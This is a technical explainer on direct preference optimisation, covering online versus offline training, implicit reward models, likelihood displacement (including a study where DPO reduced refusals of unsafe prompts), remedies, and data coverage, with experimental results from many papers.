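DPO is fully online when the generator is updated after every training step (s = 1), so the responses always come from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues call it semi-online when s is 10 or 100. If the generator is never updated, all the responses come from the starting model and the method is offline. Iterative DPO usually updates the generator less often than semi-online DPO, because developers train on a whole dataset before sampling the next one. The reference policy can stay fixed throughout training or be updated with the generator.

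People could judge the responses, but they would have to do so as fast as the training run generates them. Online DPO therefore tends to bring back the reward model and the sampling loop that the original method removed, though it still doesn't need PPO's value function.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these versions of DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method derived from PPO but without PPO's value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

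All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained one set of models on mathematics problems, using an answer checker, and another on requests from real ChatGPT users, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table's results on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, come from the first set of models, and those on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, come from the second.

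| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO used the same judge and the same loss, so the gap between them, 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2, is good evidence for the value of fresh responses. Online DPO and GRPO both used fresh responses but different losses. They scored nearly the same in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. In this experiment, fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between the two losses.

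The responses didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. In mathematics, semi-online DPO with s = 100 scored 58.9 on MATH-500, as good as fully online training. A larger s also lets the generator produce many responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. But with the reward model, training at s = 100 was too unstable to use.

Even the offline runs got their labels from the reward model or the answer checker, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO would have done with human comparisons. It also covered only one starting model. The chat scores deserve some caution because the reward model favoured long responses and the policies learned to write longer ones. The researchers allowed for this by picking the version of each model with the best length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. Scores also varied with the judge. On AlpacaEval 2,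 online DPO scored 83.1 with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 62.8 with GPT-4o.

These results favour refreshed DPO more than the programming results of Xu and colleagues do, possibly because of where the pairs came from. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model, and when all five failed they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Many of the chosen programs may therefore have been unlike anything the policy would write.

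### Does the exact loss matter?

Papers that introduce a new direct method usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran many methods in one codebase on Qwen 2.5 models. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems, and supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two of the four model sizes.

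| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| A version of GRPO | 58.0 | Not run |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the small model and the best on the large one, so a ranking from one model size is a poor guide to the ranking at another. Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of tests. ORPO came closest, averaging 4.1 points higher. With five runs per method and such a strict threshold, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

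Li used the same learning rate and number of passes throughout. This prevents extra tuning from favouring one method, but it may handicap a method that needs different values, most likely SimPO. The study lists a β of 0.1 and a SimPO margin of 0.5. If that β also applied to SimPO, the chosen response's average log-probability per token would have to exceed the rejected one's by 5 to meet the margin, which is a very large gap.

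The benchmark partly measured whether models put their answers in the required format. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the answers right under lenient marking but only 10.7% under the strict marking used for the rankings. Five methods that had differed by 19 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems.

Li attributes the gap of about 9 points between GRPO and DPO in the smaller model to online rather than offline training. But GRPO also has a different loss, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues isolates that effect better.

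The starting model can matter more than either the loss or the reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports win rates against the original chat model, excluding ties, for several kinds of training on Anthropic's dialogue data. Applying DPO directly to a Qwen chat model gave a win rate of 47%. Fine-tuning the model on example responses gave 79%, and applying DPO afterward raised this to 82%, so the 82% figure alone would greatly overstate DPO's contribution.

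Ease of tuning also affects the choice. The *StatLLaMA* (2026) team, which adapted a model for statistics, tried GRPO first. One configuration slightly improved the model's score on a statistics exam but sharply lowered its GSM8K score. The team judged GRPO too unstable and complicated for the project and switched to DPO.

### How well implicit rewards judge unseen responses

When developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs, it has to score unfamiliar responses, just as a separate reward model does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preference data, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out comparisons from the training dataset. On comparisons from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%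 of experiments, although the implicit reward was only 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

A small loss of accuracy can still matter when a model trains on the resulting labels. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma 2B and measured its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO raised the rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the new pairs, but only to 11.1% when DPO's implicit reward labelled them. Both rewards were learned from the same original comparisons.

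Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can recognise good responses without being able to write them. This challenges some researchers' suggestion that the implicit reward is less accurate than a separate reward model because a DPO policy has to do both. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and that ratio can be large while both probabilities are tiny. With β at 0.1, for example, a reward advantage of 1 for correct answers requires their total probability to rise by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference policy gave correct answers one time in a trillion, the trained policy would still almost never produce one.

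They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A one-billion-parameter model trained with DPO's loss told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the DPO-trained model didn't produce a single correct route. A highly accurate implicit reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy can produce good responses.

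The proof shows that an accurate implicit reward can exist, but not how many comparisons a model needs to learn one. It therefore doesn't refute Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy needs more data than a reward model does.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that the two kinds of reward respond differently to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the score of the other. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in a response, so training that raises it for one response may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase that uses different tokens.

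To test this, they trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All the training comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which consists mostly of general requests. The separate reward models held up better when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found a more consistent disadvantage for implicit rewards, but they tested only chat, instruction-following and summarisation. On this evidence, an implicit reward is riskier when the wording changes than when the subject does.

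### Reward models in current training

Developers now often use DPO as one stage among several. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, combined DPO on pairs labelled by a language model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Lambert, who helped to develop it, describes how several later open models use DPO:

- SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) apply it after supervised fine-tuning, to responses that include the model's step-by-step reasoning.
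- Liquid AI's LFM2 (November 2025) uses a length-averaged version on semi-online data, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
- NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combines DPO with a related loss in one offline stage. A generative reward model, meaning a language model that judges responses, scores the data.

Olmo 3 shows that DPO can still work without a reward model. Its developers drew on a finding that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. In Lambert's example, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one. Which model wrote each response determines its label, so no one has to compare the two.

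*Limite 1B* (2026) gives scores for each stage of training a small reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 77.1% before preference training, 80.5% after DPO and 85.6% after a first run of reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning and two more reinforcement-learning runs raised the score to 90.2%. Each stage built on the one before, so the scores don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have achieved alone.

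For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers don't need a learned reward model. DeepSeek used GRPO with such checks on a large scale to train its R1 model in 2025. Reward models remain useful for advice, summaries and prose, where a program usually can't check the answer. For example, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a Qwen model on Anthropic's dialogue data. The resulting model scored 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The training method, DPPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, not a version of DPO.

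Developers who want a model to handle both kinds of task have reason to use both kinds of reward. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on user requests with the reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on user requests and mathematics problems together raised accuracy to 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 65.6% instead of 62.8%, with GPT-4o as judge.

Reward models also help to prepare data for direct methods. Liu and colleagues point out that RRHF, one of the first of these methods, used a reward model to rank its candidate responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used reward scores to select pairs from several public preference datasets. Training with DPO on the resulting collection, UltraMix, gave better results than training with DPO on larger individual datasets. In such cases the training step needs no reward model, but the result still depends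 on the quality of the one used to prepare the data.

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He suspects that most labs have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance, which would explain why DPO rarely comes up at the frontier. This is a hypothesis, and his recent examples are all open-weight models, so it is weak evidence of how developers train closed models.

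## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen response's change in log-probability and the rejected one's, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, and the loss is 0.313. The loss was the same in the earlier example, where the chosen response's log-probability rose by 1 and the rejected one's fell by 9. But the chosen response became 2.7 times as likely in that example, and here it becomes about 150 times less likely.

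A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, responses outside the pair must become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

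Chosen responses often lose probability during training, sometimes by a large amount. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.4. Unrelated responses lost 27.6, while the model's own most probable output gained 5.9. The fall can also start late. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run with a small Qwen model in which the chosen response slowly gained probability before declining. Once a fall starts, it tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass.

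### How lowering one response lowers the other

Both responses depend on the same parameters, and each DPO step moves these along the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small step:

change in log π(chosen) ≈ c · ( |g_c|² − g_c · g_r )

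change in log π(rejected) ≈ c · ( g_c · g_r − |g_r|² )

Here g_c and g_r are the two gradients, |g|² is a gradient's squared length, and c is a positive number that depends on the step size, β and the pair's weight. The dot product g_c · g_r measures how much the gradients overlap.

Suppose the squared length of the gradient is 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one. If the dot product of the two gradients is 2, the chosen response gains 2c and the rejected one loses 7c. If the dot product is 5, the chosen response loses c and the rejected one loses 4c. The gap between them grows in both cases, but the probability of the chosen response falls whenever the dot product exceeds the squared length of its gradient. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall. If the chosen response has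 the longer gradient, both can rise, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe.

Suppose the chosen response is "The clinic opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays", and the rejected one is identical except that it has "eight" in place of "nine". Through the first "at", the tokens and their contexts are the same, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the next position, training raises the probability of "nine" and lowers that of "eight", as intended. The remaining tokens are the same in both responses but follow slightly different contexts. Training pushes each token's probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and the two effects don't quite cancel.

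The model computes each token's probability from a score, and training pushes that score up or down in proportion to 1 minus the token's current probability. Suppose a later token has a probability of 0.9 after "nine", in the chosen response, and 0.7 after "eight", in the rejected one. The upward push is then proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3, so the score falls. Assume also that both contexts share the same scores, that only two tokens are possible at each position, and that "nine" and "eight" start out equally likely. Then each later token loses 0.04 in log-probability for every 1 that "nine" gains. Twenty-five such tokens cancel the gain, and with a hundred, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 3 overall.

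A reviewer who corrects one word in a long draft creates a pair of responses that differ only in that word. Only the corrected word reflects the reviewer's judgement, but training also changes the probability of the unedited text after it, and that change can be larger in total.

Yuan and colleagues prove that when the two responses in a pair differ by one token, training makes that token more likely in the chosen response, makes the tokens after it less likely and leaves the tokens before it unchanged. The proof assumes that each later token is at least as probable after the chosen word as after the rejected one. If the probabilities in the example were swapped, to 0.7 after the chosen word and 0.9 after the rejected one, each later token would gain 0.12. That could happen when a reviewer corrects a word in the model's draft, because the model wrote the rest of the draft to follow the original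 word. The direction of the effect on edited drafts therefore needs to be measured.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both ended in "sentiment", it became less likely, and when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement", its probability fell further. This fits the prediction that a longer shared ending causes a larger fall.

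Better optimisation does not always avoid this problem. The formula describes a single step, but in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, the best response can lose probability even at the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had already reported in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response when few edits would turn one response into the other (a small edit distance). Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur without long responses or a large dataset. They gave models a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, briefly fine-tuned them on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

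| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

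When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely. This can happen because a language model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by a vector stored for that token. As a simplified example, suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state by 1 − 2 = −1. Each token's score changes by its own number times −1, so "No" loses 1, "Never" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

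Yuan and colleagues prove that a preferred response of one token should become more likely when only the last layer is trained and the internal states stay fixed. This seems to conflict with these results, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues lets both the last layer and the internal states change.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose a warning score called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. It adds up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, giving S_c for the chosen response and S_r for the rejected one, and computes

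CHES = S_c · S_r − |S_c|²

This resembles Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall, but uses internal states instead of gradients. In tests on UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance did not predict the falls, which is evidence against using it as a general warning sign. However, UltraFeedback pairs consist of separately written responses, so even the closest pairs may look little like a draft and a copy with one word corrected.

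In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from each of two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and marked refusals as better than answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a small ranking model chose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, when it should have raised it. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

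These models already refused often, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much like "Never" relative to "No", and probability moved to answers that complied. The training data included nothing that rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

The two models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The runs by Mouiche and Bahi and by Pipano and colleagues show the same fall in log-probability on other data, but didn't measure refusals.

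### Remedies and their costs

**A supervised term.** Developers can add the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a setting α (alpha):

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(chosen)

Training now directly penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that α is hard to set. The push on the chosen response is β times the pair's weight, plus α. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the DPO part contributes at most 0.1, so the supervised part is at least ten times as large. The DPO part also shrinks as the pair's weight falls, while α stays constant. The policy may therefore drift far from the reference policy and overfit the chosen responses. In a deliberately long run on a small part of UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues found that this method pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100%. With α at 0.1 or less,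 their loss plots looked much like those of plain DPO.

To keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely, the supervised term has to be part of preference training. When Mouiche and Bahi instead did extra supervised training before DPO, the likelihood of the chosen responses still fell by 12.2.

**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss is

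loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected − λ · max(0, −implicit reward of chosen) )

In the earlier pair, the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 15. With λ at 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which cancels the difference of 1 and returns the loss to its starting value of 0.693. If the chosen response instead gains 1 and the rejected one loses 9, there is no penalty and the loss is still 0.313.

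A large enough fall in the rejected response can still outweigh the penalty. If the rejected response loses 25 instead of 15, the difference rises to 2, and the loss after the penalty is again 0.313. The penalty also protects only responses that appear as chosen in the data. In a small artificial task, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it, and some responses outside the data still became more likely.

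Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, chose the method for a Polish language model after also trying DPO, PPO, ORPO and SimPO. They trained on about 72,000 examples but published no comparison that isolates the effect of the penalty.

**Bounded-DPO.** Cho and colleagues limit how much the loss can improve through the rejected response alone. In the DPO loss, they replace the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

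λ · π(rejected) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture can't drop below half the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. A fall of 15 in the rejected response's log probability then counts as only 0.69. If the chosen response has also fallen by 5, the loss is 0.93, which is higher than at the start of training. If the chosen response has instead risen by 1 and the rejected one has fallen by 9, the loss is 0.61. Most of any further improvement has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

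Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability if the loss never rises during training. The proof covers only a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every pair. The bound also makes training less effective when its main purpose is to suppress bad responses.

The table shows Cho and colleagues' results with Qwen 2.5 models. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

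| Training | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, but the researchers ran each configuration once and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

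Developers can also filter out pairs whose responses are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Training with DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate more than training on all the pairs with an added supervised term. Scoring a dataset takes just one pass through the model, but the filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more. If a team's data consist mainly of small edits, a filter that strict might remove most of the reviewers' contributions.

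Mouiche and Bahi reduce the influence of a rejected response once it has become very unlikely. On Pythia-410M, the chosen responses then gained about 1.2, whereas under DPO they lost 11.9. Unrelated responses lost at most 3.9 instead of 27.6. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by about 8.5 to 8.9, compared with 14.5 under DPO. Under IPO, which has a finite target for that gap, the chosen responses lost only 1.0.

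**SquaredPO**, from Pipano and colleagues, changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the KL penalty, a response whose probability has changed by a factor t contributes its reference probability times t · log t, which is lowest when t is about 0.37. This does no harm when the penalty counts every response, because any probability taken from one response must go to others. But the researchers prove that the DPO loss fits equally well with a penalty that counts only the responses in the dataset. Under that penalty, the best policy cuts those responses to about 37% of their reference probability or less, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

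SquaredPO replaces t · log t with half the square of log t, which is lowest when t is 1. In effect, β rises as a response loses probability. Chosen responses still lost probability, but less than before, and only 4.21% of those that became less likely in the first pass continued to do so in every later pass. The researchers prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

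### When a fall is harmless

Even the best policy can make a chosen response less likely. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, raters usually prefer response B to A, but the best policy lowers B from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better than both. With β at 1, any response with a reward below log Z, which is 1.03 in that example, loses probability. If the chosen response is only the better of two mediocre ones, it should lose probability to better responses.

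Training can also make a preferred response less likely by correcting an earlier overestimate. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability if its true win rate is higher than the current policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the true rate is lower. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons will therefore become less likely if the implicit rewards predict 70%.

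A fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless when the probability moves to a response with the same meaning, such as from "Yes" to the same word with a space in front of it. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

A fall in the preferred response's probability is more worrying when that response is close to ideal, such as a correct mathematical solution, an expert demonstration or a reviewer's finished edit. Few other responses are as good, so the lost probability is more likely to go to something worse. If an edit has since become outdated, however, developers may want to lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses.

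Log-probabilities alone don't show which kind of fall occurred, so developers need to sample responses from the trained model and judge them. Pipano and colleagues did this after one, two and four training passes, using GPT-4 to compare the new summaries with the starting model's. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% to 45.0% to 34.7%, while the chosen responses kept losing probability. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51%. The smaller fall in probability after one pass did no visible harm. Quality declined later as the falls grew, but more passes also increase other kinds of overfitting, so the experiment doesn't establish that displacement caused the decline.

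## How many comparisons are needed, and of which responses?

The number of comparisons needed varies by task. Developers have improved models with as few as 1,000 preference pairs, and some public recipes use more than 270,000. The choice of responses matters at least as much as the number of pairs, because the DPO loss does not directly limit the probability of responses outside those pairs.

### Responses that nobody compared

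Coverage is how fully the training data include the responses the trained policy may give. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Raters compare only A and B, and choose A. The table shows the loss on that pair with β = 1 and the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
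| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 | 1.15 |

Suppose two policies are trained on comparisons between responses A and B, and both make A ten times as probable as B. They have the same loss, but one of them gives a third response, C, 89% of the time. No rater has judged C, so it could be the best response or the worst.

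The policy that training produces depends on the network. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and the policy would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.08 and 0.13. In a real network, the three responses share parameters, so C's score changes too, and the comparisons of A and B don't control whether it rises or falls.

RLHF limits this by sampling. When the policy starts to give C often, C appears among the sampled responses and its rising probability adds to the KL penalty. With β at 1, RLHF would settle on the second policy only if the reward model scored C 2.9 points above A. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.29 would be enough. Sampling doesn't show whether C is good, however, because the reward model's score for C is still a guess based on comparisons of other responses.

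Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general version of this difference. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy and that the learned reward is accurate on average over that policy's responses. DPO then needs global coverage: no policy that training could produce may give a response more than C times its reference probability, for some fixed number C. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence is at most 2R/β, so it can't leave that region. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

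C · √(average squared error of the learned reward)

but RLHF's C is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

This result is about worst cases. The counterexample for DPO uses a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model hardly ever assigns. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it limits the divergence to 20, which would allow a policy to give only responses that are almost 500 million times as likely as under the reference model.

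Song and colleagues also tested a compromise, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. In the example, this penalty would be lower for the first policy than for the second. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the win rate judged by GPT-4 was 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO. The KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. HyPO scored below published PPO results, and it requires sampling during training.

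### Avoiding over-optimisation

Over-optimisation in DPO means that the loss keeps falling while the model's responses get worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports this in every model trained. The win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data, then fell. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not pick the best version of the model.

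One remedy is pessimism, which means discounting rewards that the data support poorly. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have guarantees only if developers know how likely each response was to enter the dataset, or have a policy that approximates this. Developers often have neither. UltraFeedback, for instance, mixes responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

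Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, measures uncertainty by disagreement between several policies:

1. Divide the preference pairs into L equal parts.
2. On each part, train a small add-on to the model with a DPO loss that asks for a slightly smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses.
3. Measure each policy's implicit reward for a response relative to its average for the responses that raters compared in the other parts.
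4. Take the lowest of the L values as the response's reward, and generate responses from the best policy for that reward.

Suppose the two trained policies in the table are the members of such a group, with β at 1. Relative to the average for A and B, both give A a reward of 1.15 and B a reward of −1.15. The first gives C 1.74 and the second gives it 4.03. PEPO uses the lower value for C, which reproduces the first policy. This avoids the more extreme second policy, but C still gets 45% of the probability because both members give it a higher reward than A, and PEPO can't correct an error shared by all the members.

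In theory, PEPO competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well. The measure of coverage, averaged over prompts, is

C* = sum over responses of (policy's probability)² / (probability in the data)

If the data are half A and half B, a policy that gives A ten times as often as B and never gives C has a C* of 1.7. Any policy that sometimes gives C has an infinite C*, so the theorem gives no guarantee relative to that policy. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C* of any policy, which is infinite here.

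The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that true rewards lie in a limited range, and that there are finitely many prompts and responses, each with its own adjustable probability. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For real text, that number is so large that developers can't use the theorem to decide how much data to collect. The theorem also requires 19 policies for 95% confidence with a single prompt and three responses, while two or three policies were enough to stop the decline in the experiments.

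The experimental results are therefore more useful than the theorem. On AlpacaEval 2, PEPO's best version beat the starting Llama 8B model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Using more policies sometimes worsened results because each was trained on less data. PEPO must also run all its policies to generate a response, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

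### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Developers building a preference dataset can try to improve the chosen responses or pair them with worse rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had previously undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

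| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from second worst to best added almost 11 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from second best to worst added only 3. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues ran another test that held the average gap roughly constant. Better chosen responses still added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only about 1 point.

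If the chosen responses stay fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy and β is small, a DPO step roughly matches a supervised fine-tuning step on the chosen response plus a KL penalty. In one test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to point the other way, arguing that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. They started from the same Tülu 3 model and used the 271,000 prompts of the full Tülu 3 recipe. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones, with no judge. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, with responses from much stronger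 models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings and went far beyond the number in the training data. Such extrapolation can allow weak pairs to improve a stronger model when the direction is good, but it can also lead a policy to give responses of a kind that nobody has judged.

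A larger quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Both took their chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected responses from one of the next two sizes down, so training lowered the probability of responses that were better than the model's own. The probability of the chosen responses also fell.

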